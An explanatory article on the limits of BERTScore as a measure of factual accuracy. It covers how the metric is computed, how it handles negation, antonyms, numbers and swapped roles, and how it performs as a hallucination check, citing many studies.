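# Limits of BERTScore as a measure of factual accuracy

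## What BERTScore computes and how it came to be used to check facts

BERTScore scores machine-written text, called the candidate, by comparing it with a reference, a text that someone has accepted as correct. The score reaches 1 when the two match completely. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) proposed the metric in *BERTScore* for judging translations and image captions, where many wordings can be equally good. Researchers and companies have since also used it to help decide whether an answer is factually correct.

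*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies how BERTScore handles numbers in financial text. It reports a score of 0.97 between "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 2% changed to 20%. At most one of the two versions can be true of the same company over the same period, but BERTScore does not compare 2 with 20 as quantities.

### The calculation

BERTScore first splits both texts into tokens, the units a language model reads. A common word is usually one token, while a word missing from the model's vocabulary is split into several. An encoder, a language model such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder processes the whole sentence at once, so each vector, called a contextual embedding, depends on the surrounding words. For example, "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another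 beside "loan". Zhang and colleagues take the vectors from a layer partway through the encoder (the 17th of 24 in the large RoBERTa model they recommend for English) because scores based on the final layers agreed less well with human ratings.

BERTScore then compares every token in one text with every token in the other by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If every vector has length 1, the cosine equals the inner product. We write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of reference token $i$ and candidate token $j$.

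Greedy matching then pairs each token with the most similar token of the other text, wherever that token stands and even if it already has a partner. Averaging the best matches of the reference's tokens gives recall, and averaging those of the candidate's tokens gives precision. F1, the figure people usually quote, is the harmonic mean of the two. For a reference of $K$ tokens and a candidate of $L$ tokens:

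$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}$$

$$P = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\max_{i}\, s_{ij}$$

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An optional weighting lets rare tokens count for more in these averages.

In a small example, the reference is "profits rose sharply" and the candidate is "profits fell very sharply". The similarities in this table are invented for illustration; a real encoder would give different ones.

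| Reference token | profits | fell | very | sharply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| profits | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| rose | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| sharply | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Recall averages the highest number in each row: (0.98 + 0.88 + 0.96) / 3 = 0.94. Precision averages the highest in each column. The word "very" has no counterpart in the reference, so it is matched with "sharply" at 0.70, even though "sharply" already has a closer match. Precision is therefore (0.98 + 0.88 + 0.70 + 0.96) / 4 = 0.88. F1 is 2 × 0.88 × 0.94 / (0.88 + 0.94) = 0.91, although the candidate describes a fall and the reference describes a rise. In this example, the superfluous "very" lowers the score more than the reversal does.

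Cosine similarity can in principle go down to −1, but raw scores occupy a much narrower band near the top. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer baseline rescaling,

$$\hat{F} = \frac{F-b}{1-b},$$

where $b$ is the average score of a million random sentence pairs for the language and encoder in question. One German-to-English translation model went from a raw F1 of 0.9433 to 0.6642 this way; the ranking of systems stays the same, and the only purpose of the step is to make the numbers easier to read.

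### What it was built for and tested on

BERTScore was meant to improve on older metrics that count exact overlaps. BLEU, long the standard in machine translation, counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the candidate shares with the reference. A paraphrase shares few of them, so for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". Contextual embeddings fix this because "foreign" and "imported" get similar vectors in such sentences. Zhang and colleagues also objected that BLEU only mildly penalises a change in word order that swaps cause and effect across long phrases. They expected embeddings that reflect the whole sentence to do better.

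The main test in the original BERTScore paper used data from WMT18, the 2018 round of an annual machine-translation evaluation, with the output of 149 systems in 14 language pairs. It measured how closely each metric's scores followed those of human raters. For single sentences translated from German into English, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order) was 0.550 for BERTScore F1 and 0.415 for BLEU. When scores were averaged over each system's output, the two metrics were much closer, with Pearson correlations of 0.999 for BERTScore F1 and 0.971 for BLEU on the same language pair.

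The second test covered twelve systems from the COCO 2015 image-captioning challenge. The human measure was the share of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as a human-written one. Of BERTScore's three scores, only recall correlated strongly with this measure, at 0.888. F1 correlated at 0.322 and precision at −0.105, while BLEU correlated at −0.019.

Neither test labeled sentences as factually correct or incorrect. Mistranslated facts do lower human ratings, so factual errors affected the WMT18 comparison, but the ratings also reflected clumsy grammar, omissions and other flaws. A metric can match such ratings well on average and still miss a single wrong word that makes a sentence false.

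The paper comes closest to testing for that in an experiment with PAWS, a set of sentence pairs in which word swaps can change the meaning, as when "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York". The experiment uses AUROC, the chance that a random true paraphrase scores higher than a random false one, with 0.5 for guessing. BERTScore F1 reached 0.685, compared with 0.527 for BLEU, another general-purpose metric. A BERT classifier trained on such pairs reached 0.831.

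Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that BERTScore "finds it difficult to detect factual errors". They show examples from 560 German-to-English translations, ranked from most to least similar to the reference by human raters and by BERTScore. One candidate says that job-seekers lack English, where the reference says they lack German. Human raters ranked it 558th, while BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another candidate says that Hungary closed its border on Tuesday night instead of Monday night. Human raters ranked it 413th, and BERTScore ranked it 135th.

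Metrics are often used for tasks they weren't designed for. In their review of evaluation methods, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers designed most metrics for one particular task, and that their applicability to other tasks is doubtful. They also warn that embedding-based metrics may treat sentences with opposite meanings as similar.

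### Similarity, faithfulness and truth

Similarity is how alike two texts are, and BERTScore measures one version of it. A text is faithful if a given source or reference supports its claims, and factually correct if its claims are true.

Work on summarisation often treats the last two as the same. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, treat the source article as the "world" against which a summary's facts are judged. In their scheme, the sentence "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine" is an error if the article does not contain that information, even if the sentence is true. Conversely, a summary can be false because it faithfully repeats a mistake in the source.

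*MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark in which models write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, includes a roughly similar condition in which the source material is negated. Gemini Flash 2.5 had a mean BERTScore F1 of 0.855 with the correct sources and 0.845 with the negated ones, a difference about the size of the standard error.

Some evaluations measure semantic similarity and factual accuracy separately. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) treats an F1 of 0.9120 against reference summaries as evidence of "strong semantic fidelity" and uses a separate module to check individual propositions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports both BERTScore and a claim-by-claim measure of factual correctness. The benchmark's metrics correlate substantially overall, but GPT-OSS 120B ranked 2nd on factual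 correctness and 29th on BERTScore, a gap at least partly due to the length of its answers.

### Three uses as a check on facts

Scoring an answer against a reference is the use closest to BERTScore's original design, but the result is now labeled differently. AWS's documentation, *Model evaluation task types in Amazon Bedrock*, lists BERTScore as the computed metric for "Accuracy" in text summarization. The score measures similarity to the reference, so a customer who takes "Accuracy" to mean factual accuracy will misread it.

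Exam questions make the difference easy to see because a wrong answer normally shares vocabulary with the right one. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a study of language models on two Greek examination benchmarks, a completely wrong mathematics answer received a BERTScore of 0.70 but 0.0 from an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade another model's answer. Across one of the benchmarks, Llama-8B averaged 65.68% by BERTScore and 30.81% by the judge. The judge sometimes gave a wrong answer a quarter of the marks for effort, but such leniency would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

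Summaries often have no reference summary, or only a poor one, but they always have a source article, so BERTScore can compare the summary with the article instead. This comparison usually uses precision alone. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) describes matching each token of the summary to a token of the article and averaging the similarity scores. Recall would make little sense here because it would penalize the summary for everything it rightly leaves out.

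Pagnoni and colleagues collected human judgements on 2,250 machine-written summaries and compared a range of metrics with those judgements. BERTScore against the article had the highest correlation, ahead of several metrics designed for factuality, but it was still only 0.27. In preliminary runs for *TRUE* (2022), a later comparison of such metrics, precision again did better than the other variants. *TRUE* used an encoder with extra training in natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

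The same formula is also used in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) splits an answer into factual points, scores each point against every retrieved document, and moves the citation to the document with the highest score. Human auditors checked the results on 50 questions. Off-the-shelf BERTScore improved the system's overall accuracy by 2.6%, compared with 12.7% for plain keyword overlap. The BERTScore method matched the best keyword-based method, at 15.8%, only after fine-tuning on examples of supporting and non-supporting documents. The task is easier than fact-checking because the method only has to pick the likeliest document and does not have to decide whether any of them supports the claim.

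**Answer against other samples.** The third use needs no outside text at all. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, start from the idea that a model will repeat what it has learned and vary what it invents. They put the same question to the model again $N$ times, with some randomness switched on, and check whether each sentence of the original answer recurs. With BERTScore as the comparison, the score for sentence $r_i$ is

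$$S_{\text{BERT}}(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{k}\,\mathcal{B}(r_i, s_k^n),$$

where $s_k^n$ is the $k$-th sentence of the $n$-th sample and $\mathcal{B}$ is the BERTScore of the two sentences. For each sample, one takes the sentence most similar to $r_i$; then one averages over the samples and subtracts from 1. A high value suggests a hallucination, meaning a claim that the model made up. The assumption can fail in both directions, since a model may repeat the same falsehood every time, and two samples that contradict each other may still look alike to the encoder.

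Manakul and colleagues tried this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, with 20 samples for each passage and human labels on all 1,908 sentences. The labels were reasonably reliable: where two annotators had labelled the same sentences as factual or not, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.748 (Cohen's kappa). The study scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score 72.96, because about 73% of the sentences contained an error. BERTScore reached 81.96, compared with 92.50 for an NLI model in the same role and 93.42 for a language model asked directly whether each sample supported the sentence.

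In the same paper, Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. For the language-model check, the correlation with human scores for whole passages rose from 78.32 to 85.90. For BERTScore, it barely changed, from 58.18 to 58.71, even though the comparison was now with correct text.

SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore is still used as a baseline. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five samples per question on 17 datasets and four open-weight models, using labels from an LLM judge. Its AUROC ranged from 0.53, on multilingual questions with Qwen3-14B, to 0.79, on tool-use tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. The NLI version was not reliably better. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about even on question answering (0.73 for BERTScore, 0.74 for NLI), and BERTScore did better on scientific reasoning (0.74, against 0.53 for NLI).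 In *BEACON* (2026), a proxy for the BERTScore version had an AUROC of 0.58, and no other baseline exceeded 0.60.

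## Why one changed word costs so little: averaging and matching

BERTScore is an average over tokens, so a token that makes a sentence false carries no more weight than any other. Suppose a reference and a candidate have $n$ tokens each and differ in only one. The other $n-1$ tokens match perfectly, and the two differing tokens are each other's best match, with similarity $s$. Then

$$P = R = \frac{(n-1)+s}{n} = 1-\frac{1-s}{n}.$$

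Precision and recall are equal here, so their harmonic mean, F1, has the same value. The changed token therefore lowers F1 by $(1-s)/n$.

Suppose the changed word has a similarity of $s = 0.85$ to the original, an illustrative value (the next section explains why even opposites get high similarities). In a sentence of 12 tokens, the penalty is 0.15/12 = 0.0125, so the score is 0.9875. In an answer of 120 tokens, the penalty is 0.00125 and the score is 0.99875. It would take 40 such replacements to lower the longer answer's score to 0.95.

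An encoder that separated the two words more sharply would lower the score further, but even at $s = 0$ the mismatch would lower it by only 0.083 in the short sentence and 0.0083 in the long answer. Greedy matching also makes a low $s$ less likely, because a token with a poor counterpart can pair with any other token that resembles it more. However, a word that the encoder splits into three tokens counts three times, so a rare name can weigh more than a common verb.

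### The effect on neighbouring words

The derivation assumes that the unchanged tokens still match perfectly. In practice their vectors depend on the surrounding words, so the edit shifts them a little too. If $d_i$ is the amount by which the best match of unchanged token $i$ falls below 1, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{(1-s)+\sum_i d_i}{n}.$$

Suppose six neighbouring tokens each lose 0.02 in similarity, again an illustrative value. The penalty then rises from 0.0125 to 0.0225 for the 12-token sentence, and from 0.00125 to 0.00225 for the 120-token answer.

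Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, measured how far the effect of changing one word spreads through a sentence. They took 64,000 sentences of 14 tokens, replaced one randomly chosen word in each with a random word from the corpus, and recorded how far BERT's vector at every position moved. The effect was significant across about seven words. They didn't report it as a cosine, so the result doesn't show how much the shifts would lower BERTScore. Many of the random replacements also broke the grammar, and a fluent substitution such as "fell" for "rose" probably shifts the neighbouring words' vectors less.

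In another experiment, Schmidt and Hofmann joined halves of unrelated Wikipedia sentences at a shared conjunction. Their BERT-based score was lower for these sentences than for real ones, even at words more than ten tokens from the join. Effects on distant words can therefore add to the penalty for a changed word, but BERTScore still divides the sum by $n$.

### An inserted "not"

When a candidate repeats the reference and adds "not", every reference token keeps its partner. Apart from the shift in context, recall stays at 1. Precision now averages over $n+1$ tokens, one of which has no proper counterpart:

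$$P = 1-\frac{1-s}{n+1}.$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between "not" and the reference token closest to it. With $n = 12$ and an illustrative $s$ of 0.70, precision is 0.977 and F1 is 0.988. F1 falls only about half as much as precision because recall is unchanged. Inserting "not" lowers F1 by 0.0117, slightly less than replacing the word above did, even though "not" has a much worse match.

If the reference already contains a "not" in another clause, the score drops even less, because BERTScore can match the inserted "not" to that one.

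Deleting a "not" has the reverse effect, lowering recall while precision stays near 1. This matters when a summary is scored against its source article by precision alone. If the article says that a drug did not reduce mortality and the summary says that it did, nearly every word of the summary can still be closely matched to a word in the article.

The only other place the negation could register is in the vectors of the surrounding words. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) tested whether those vectors reveal that a sentence contains "not". They took 80,000 sentences, half of them containing "not", and picked one other token from each. A small classifier then used only that token's vector to predict whether "not" was present. Its accuracy was between 72.1% and 76.6% for four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, compared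 with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell with distance from the "not", and at equal distance it was about three points higher for tokens inside the part of the sentence that the negation affects.

The vectors of neighbouring words carry a trace of "not", but it is about as strong as the trace an ordinary word leaves. With vectors from the large RoBERTa model, classifiers detected "not" with 76.6% accuracy, and similar classifiers detected "house", "often", "big" and "wrote" with 75.2% to 81.2% accuracy, although "not" changes the meaning far more. A trained classifier can also detect a faint pattern that barely changes the cosine similarity, which is all that BERTScore uses.

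### Swapped roles

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words. Greedy matching pairs each token with the same token in the other text, regardless of position. If the vectors didn't depend on context, precision, recall and F1 would all be exactly 1. The whole penalty must come from context, which gives "Florida" a slightly different vector after "to" than after "from".

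This example comes from PAWS, a set of word-swapped sentence pairs that tests that signal almost in isolation. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, tagged each word of a sentence by its part of speech or as a name, then used a language model to refill the slots with the same words in another order. This gives pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Human raters corrected the grammar, and five of them judged whether each pair meant the same. Only pairs on which at least four agreed were kept. In the part based on questions from the website Quora, 31.3% of the pairs are true paraphrases. True and false pairs alike consist of almost the same words, so vocabulary is of little use in telling them apart.

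BERTScore F1's AUROC of 0.685 comes from this part of PAWS. On ordinary Quora question pairs, it reached 0.761. In the BERTScore paper, Zhang and colleagues take the small drop as a sign of robustness, and BERTScore did beat all seven rival metrics that had no training on such pairs. Those rivals scored between 0.527 and 0.650 on the swapped pairs. But an AUROC of 0.685 means that a false paraphrase outscores a true one in nearly a third of random comparisons. CharacTER, which counts character edits, also had a smaller drop than BERTScore, from 0.698 to 0.650.

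The BERTScore paper lists 0.831 for a BERT classifier trained on swapped pairs beside AUROC values, but that figure, from Zhang, Baldridge and He, is the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score about 0.31 on that measure here, compared with 0.5 on AUROC. Their accuracy figures are easier to interpret. BERT trained only on ordinary question pairs classified 33.5% of the swapped pairs correctly, because it labelled nearly all of them as paraphrases. With about 12,000 swapped pairs added to its training, it reached 85.0%, while always answering "not a paraphrase" would give roughly 69%. BERT can therefore learn to tell who does what to whom when it reads both sentences together and is trained on the distinction, but matching tokens by cosine similarity captures much less of that distinction.

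The context signal can be even weaker in longer texts, where whole steps can move without changing the words around each token. *Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions* (2025) describes a test with 22 sets of machine-written sewing instructions. Shuffling the steps made the instructions impossible to follow, but the mean BERTScore against hand-written instructions only fell from 0.881 to 0.878. A score based on which pieces are joined in which order fell from 0.512 to 0.272. Judging by the 0.512, the original instructions were far from perfect, so some of the shuffling replaced one wrong order with another. That can't explain the difference between the two scores, because both were calculated on the same texts.

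### Weighting rare words

BERTScore's optional weighting for rare tokens uses inverse document frequency (idf), which is high for tokens that occur in few of the reference texts. For a test set with $M$ references, the weight of token $w$ is

$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = -\log\frac{m_w}{M},$$

where $m_w$ is the number of references that contain $w$. Recall then becomes a weighted average,

$$R_{\mathrm{idf}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(x_i)\,\max_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(x_i)},$$

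with $x_i$ for the $i$-th reference token, and precision changes in the same way.

Inverse document frequency (idf) weighting makes BERTScore more sensitive to a wrong name and less sensitive to a negation. Suppose that "not" occurs in 150 of 1,000 references and a certain surname in just one. Using natural logarithms, their idf weights are 1.9 and 6.9. If the weights in a 12-token sentence add up to 40, the surname makes up 17% of the recall average, compared with 8% under equal weighting. Replacing it at $s = 0.85$ lowers recall by 0.026 instead of 0.0125. An inserted "not" makes up 4.5% of the precision average instead of 7.7%, so at $s = 0.70$ it lowers precision by 0.014 instead of 0.023.

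Rare numbers gain weight just as rare names do, but how much depends on the test set. In a collection of earnings reports, "rose" and "fell" may be so frequent that they get little weight, even though they decide whether a statement is true. An unusual name may also consist of several common word pieces, none of which gets a high weight.

Zhang and colleagues got mixed results from weighting rare words more heavily. On image captions, the weighting raised the correlation of BERTScore recall with human judgements from 0.888 to 0.917. On PAWS, it raised the AUROC of F1 from 0.685 to 0.693. It made little difference for single translated sentences. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.404 to 0.408 for Czech to English, stayed at 0.550 for German to English and fell from 0.546 to 0.537 for English to Finnish. They left the weighting off for most of their experiments. None of these tests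 separates wrong names from wrong negations, so they don't show whether the weighting's effects on the two cancel out.

### Near-copies with an error against correct paraphrases

The small penalty for an error matters more because a correct paraphrase can score lower than a false sentence. BERTScore penalizes the paraphrase in the same way for every word it changes. If $m$ of $n$ tokens differ from the reference and each has a best-match similarity of $s$, the score drops by $m(1-s)/n$. Five harmless synonyms at 0.85 therefore lower the score five times as much as one false word at 0.85.

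Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translations by how close each was to its reference, with rank 1 the closest. The translations include examples of both kinds, among them the two mistranslations already described.

| Difference from the reference | Rank by people | Rank by BERTScore | Rank by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "English" instead of "the German language" | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| Tuesday night instead of Monday night | 413 | 135 | 55 |
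| "running" missing from "His car was still running in the driveway" | 299 | 49 | 71 |
| Correct paraphrase about most staff being men | 77 | 525 | 553 |
| Correct paraphrase about wage gains picking up | 140 | 464 | 514 |
| "5ft 11in" given as "1,80 metres" | 124 | 551 | 528 |

The reference in the fourth row is "Currently the majority of staff are men", and the candidate is "At the moment the men predominate among the staff". People ranked this translation near the top, but BERTScore ranked it near the bottom, almost 400 places below the one that confuses German with English. In the car sentence, as when "not" is deleted, every word left in the candidate has a match in the reference, so only recall falls.

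Zhang and colleagues picked these examples because the rankings disagreed strongly, so the table can't show how often this happens. BLEU has the same problem in these examples, ranking the wrong weekday even higher than BERTScore did and the paraphrase about male staff even lower.

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, measured the effect more systematically. For each German sentence, they had a faulty machine translation, a corrected version, and an independent human translation. They first used the independent translation as the reference, and BERTScore gave the corrected version a higher score than the faulty one in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of error.

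Then they used the corrected version as the reference. Now the faulty translation shared most of the reference's wording, while the independent translation was correct but worded differently. BERTScore scored the correct one higher in only 44% to 50% of cases for six of the seven error types, which is no better than chance. For the seventh, words left untranslated, the figure was 73%. Accuracy improved as the number of errors grew, as expected of an average, because several errors together can lower the score more than a different style does. BLEU did much worse, at less than 13% for every error type.

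Hanna and Bojar also tested BERTScore on English essays by non-native writers, using corrections from several annotators. Sentences with one error left in scored 0.841 on average against another annotator's corrected version, and the same sentences without the error scored 0.850. A single error therefore lowered the score, but only by 0.009, even after baseline rescaling, which stretches the scale. Most of these errors were grammatical rather than factual. An independently corrected version scored 0.865, so the choice of annotator affected the score more than the error did.

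BERTScore was particularly unreliable on small grammatical words. In a separate set of test sentences built around specific linguistic difficulties, it ranked the correct translation above the wrong ones in 75.5% of cases overall, but in only 42.9% of those about function words, such as the tag in "You're crazy, aren't you?". The categories were small and didn't include negation. But "not" is also a function word, and wrongly adding or dropping it leaves all the content words in place, so BERTScore may be unreliable on negation too.

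### Shared topic and shared information

In longer texts, most of the tokens BERTScore matches don't come from phrases that express the same information. In *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2021) examined which tokens BERTScore pairs when it compares a machine-written summary with a reference summary. They used news summaries from the TAC 2008 evaluation campaign, in which experts had marked every phrase that expressed the same information in both texts. They then calculated how much of the matched tokens' total similarity came from phrases with the same marking.

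On average, 15% of the BERTScore total came from information shared by the summary and its reference, compared with 25% for ROUGE, an older metric that counts shared words. In 83% of the summaries, the BERTScore share was less than a quarter. A low share is expected when a summary has little in common with its reference, but the rest of the summary still adds to its BERTScore because greedy matching pairs every token with one in the other text.

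Deutsch and Roth also sorted the matches by the kind of word involved. Nouns, verbs, names and other words that indicate the topic accounted for 57.9% of the total, and very common words such as "the" and "of" for 32.4%. Only 0.9% came from verbs that matched together with their subject or object, so that the two texts agreed on at least part of who did what. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, this share was 3.2%. The groups overlap. Defining information as a verb with its subject or object also misses some facts, such as the nationality in "the Turkish journalist", but Deutsch and Roth doubt that counting such phrases would change the result much. They conclude that ROUGE and BERTScore mostly measure whether two summaries discuss the same topics, and only to a small extent whether they contain the same information.

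This also helps explain how metrics of this kind can agree well with human ratings and still miss false statements. When Deutsch and Roth restricted ROUGE to noun phrases, which convey the topic but hardly any claims, its correlation with human ratings of whole summarisation systems was 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the full version. They didn't repeat this with BERTScore, but for ROUGE, matching the topic was enough to rank the systems almost as well. Matching the topic is much less help in telling a right answer from a wrong one, because two answers to the same question usually share their topic.

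## Why opposites, numbers and names get similar vectors

Averaging only partly explains why one false word lowers BERTScore so little. The false word also tends to have a vector close to that of the word it replaces, because of the way encoders learn.

### Words that fit the same gaps

BERT learned mostly by filling gaps in ordinary text, predicting hidden words from the words on either side. Words that fit the same gaps end up with similar vectors. That works well for synonyms, but opposites fit the same gaps too. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) had BERT complete the sentence "Most smokers find that quitting is very ...". The large version's five most probable endings were, in order, "difficult", "easy", "effective", "dangerous" and "hard".

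The distributional hypothesis in linguistics is that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) traces text encoders' insensitivity to negation and antonyms to this hypothesis. Its example uses MPNet, a newer encoder further trained on a billion sentence pairs, which produces one vector per sentence. MPNet gives "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

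Words for weekdays, countries and currencies can get similar vectors for the same reason opposites do. Words in the same category, called co-hyponyms, can usually replace one another without making a sentence sound odd. *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches based on Neural Language Models* (2020) found that most of the replacements several language models proposed for nouns were synonyms or co-hyponyms. The co-hyponyms of "Monday" are the other six days, and each of them makes the sentence about Hungary's border false. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a paper on a large graph of Turkish synonyms, cites earlier findings that antonyms and co-hyponyms can look as similar as real synonyms, and that the problem persists in modern embeddings. The same reasoning applies to names of people and companies, though how close two names are depends on how often and where each appeared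 in the training text.

Language models pick up the difference between synonyms and opposites, but cosine similarity hardly shows it. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise the relation between two words from a model's internal vectors, using 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, two kinds of broader and narrower terms, and unrelated words. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer gave 98% accuracy on antonyms and 74% on synonyms. But in the middle layers of all three models tested, cosine similarity barely separated the two relations. Unlike BERT, which is an encoder, these models read text from left to right, and Diera and Scherp caution that encoders may store such relations differently.

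It's debatable whether a high similarity between opposites is a mistake. "Hot" and "cold" both describe temperature and differ in little besides direction, so they belong close together on a general scale of relatedness. Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, in *The Importance of Context in the Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, found that embeddings fail to match human judgements of antonyms. They suggest this is because embeddings leave out the context in which people make such judgements. Someone checking a quarterly report cares about the one respect in which "rose" and "fell" differ, but cosine similarity gives that difference no special weight.

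### Identical surroundings

When a candidate copies the reference except for one word, the two differing words also have the same surrounding words and the same position. Contextual embeddings encode both, so the two vectors are more alike than they would be if the words appeared in unrelated sentences.

A correct rewording can lower the score even of the words it keeps. Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2022), in *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings*, compared BERT's vectors for words in short paraphrases. The highest similarities were between identical words that played the same part in both phrases, but these fell as the words' positions moved further apart (a rank correlation of −0.29). The word "action" had a similarity of only 0.28 between "plans of action for the implementation" and "action plan for the implementation". These figures come from BERT's last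 layer, where identical words differed more than in earlier layers, so the effect is probably weaker in the layers that BERTScore uses.

Burdick and colleagues also measured synonyms. They took one-word paraphrases that people had given the top rating and ran each word through BERT on its own. The average similarity was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12. "Garbage" and "trash" scored 0.96, while "fervor" and "enthusiasm" scored 0.52. These similarities can't be compared directly with BERTScore's, which come from a different layer and from words in full sentences. But the spread alone is a problem for fact-checking, because a wrong word could easily match better than a right one.

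### Translations that reverse the sentiment

Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, tested how much a reversed opinion lowers the score. They took 100 restaurant reviews and made four altered versions of each. For "But the staff was so horrible to us", these were:

- "horrible to him", an error that leaves the sentiment unchanged
- "nice to us", a critical error
- "nice to him", which combines the two
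- "But the team was so to him", which is nonsense

In one study, BERTScore averaged 0.85 for one critical error. For each of the three metrics in the study, the averages for the harmless and critical errors were within 0.03 of each other. Only the nonsense scored far lower. In one review, changing "the best" pizza to "the worst" gave a BERTScore of 0.86, and changing "thin crusted" to "thin layer" gave 0.90. The change that reversed the meaning correctly scored lower, but only by 0.04.

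"Harmless" refers only to sentiment, because if the staff were horrible to us, "horrible to him" is also false. The comparison shows that BERTScore penalises different one-word errors by similar amounts, however serious they are. It doesn't test whether an error scores lower than a correct rewording.

Saadany and Orăsan also tested 1,700 real tweets, translated by Twitter's built-in system, and BERTScore did better on these. For the 1,400 tweets originally in English, they translated the output back into English and compared it with the original. The average score fell steadily as the number of sentiment errors rose from zero to two. For the 300 Arabic and Spanish tweets, translations with a sentiment error scored about 0.08 lower on average than those without. Part of these drops may reflect general translation quality, since a tweet that the system mistranslates in one place may also be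 translated clumsily elsewhere. Individual scores also varied widely among tweets with one or two sentiment errors, so the averages are a poor guide to any single translation.

A second paper by Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues, *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021), describes a tweet whose correct translation is "What is this amount of happiness, I don't understand!" Twitter's system produced "anger" instead of "happiness", and BERTScore scored the result 0.85. The researchers also tried SBERT, a version of BERT trained to produce one vector per sentence. It scored the mistranslation 0.61 and a correct rewording with "cheerfulness" 0.79, ranking the two correctly. The paper doesn't give a BERTScore for the rewording, and SBERT's 0.79 can't be used instead because it is on a different scale.

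Neither paper states whether its BERTScores are raw, but they may well be rescaled. The sentence about happiness has about 12 tokens, so even a similarity of 0 for the changed word would lower a raw score by only 0.083. For the raw score to fall to 0.85, changes in the vectors of the surrounding words would have to lower it by another 0.067. The German-to-English example in the original BERTScore paper implies a baseline of about 0.83, and with that baseline a rescaled 0.85 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.97.

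Saadany and colleagues then compared the metrics with human ratings of 400 translated tweets. In 300, the only error was in the sentiment; the other 100 conveyed the sentiment correctly. The reference translations kept as much of the machine's wording as possible, so that little besides the sentiment would affect the scores. No metric had a correlation above 0.39 with the human ratings.

Their remedy, SAM, looks up the words that differ in a dictionary of positive and negative words and lowers the score according to how far apart they are:

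$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score}\times\left(1-\frac{|S_r-S_h|}{2}\right),$$

where $S_r$ and $S_h$ are the average sentiment of the unmatched words in the reference and the candidate, with stronger words counting for more. "Happiness" has a value of 0.856 and "anger" −0.669, which brings the 0.85 down to 0.20. Across the 400 tweets, the adjustment raised BERTScore's correlation with the human ratings to 0.59. So a good part of what BERTScore missed was information that a dictionary can supply. The dictionary doesn't help when the words stay the same but the roles change, as when "I was saddened by him" becomes "I made him sad". It would also be of no use for a wrong weekday.

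### How well encoders handle "not"

Early tests suggested that BERT ignored negation almost completely. Ettinger used 18 nouns and their categories to build 72 simple sentences, such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree", and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to true and false endings. BERT always rated the true ending as more probable in the affirmative sentences, but never in the negated ones. For example, it rated "bird" above "tree" even after "A robin is not a".

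BERT did better on negated sentences that people might actually say. In a small extra set that included the sentence about quitting smoking, the smaller BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in 87.5% of cases, and the larger one did so in 100%. Ettinger attributes this to such statements being more common in the training data. People rarely write that a robin is not a tree, so a model trained to predict ordinary text has little basis for giving that ending a high probability.

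Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, repeated the robin test with far more sentences. They counted how often the model's top prediction changed between the affirmative and the negated sentence. For the smaller BERT, it changed in 16.7% of the original 18 pairs, but in 53.5% of 770 new pairs built from a template and 35.9% of 750 pairs written by GPT-3. For the large RoBERTa model, the figures on the new sets were 64.5% and 69.5%. They conclude that the small size of the earlier test may have skewed its result. However, these percentages measure only how often adding "not" changes the prediction, not whether the new prediction is correct.

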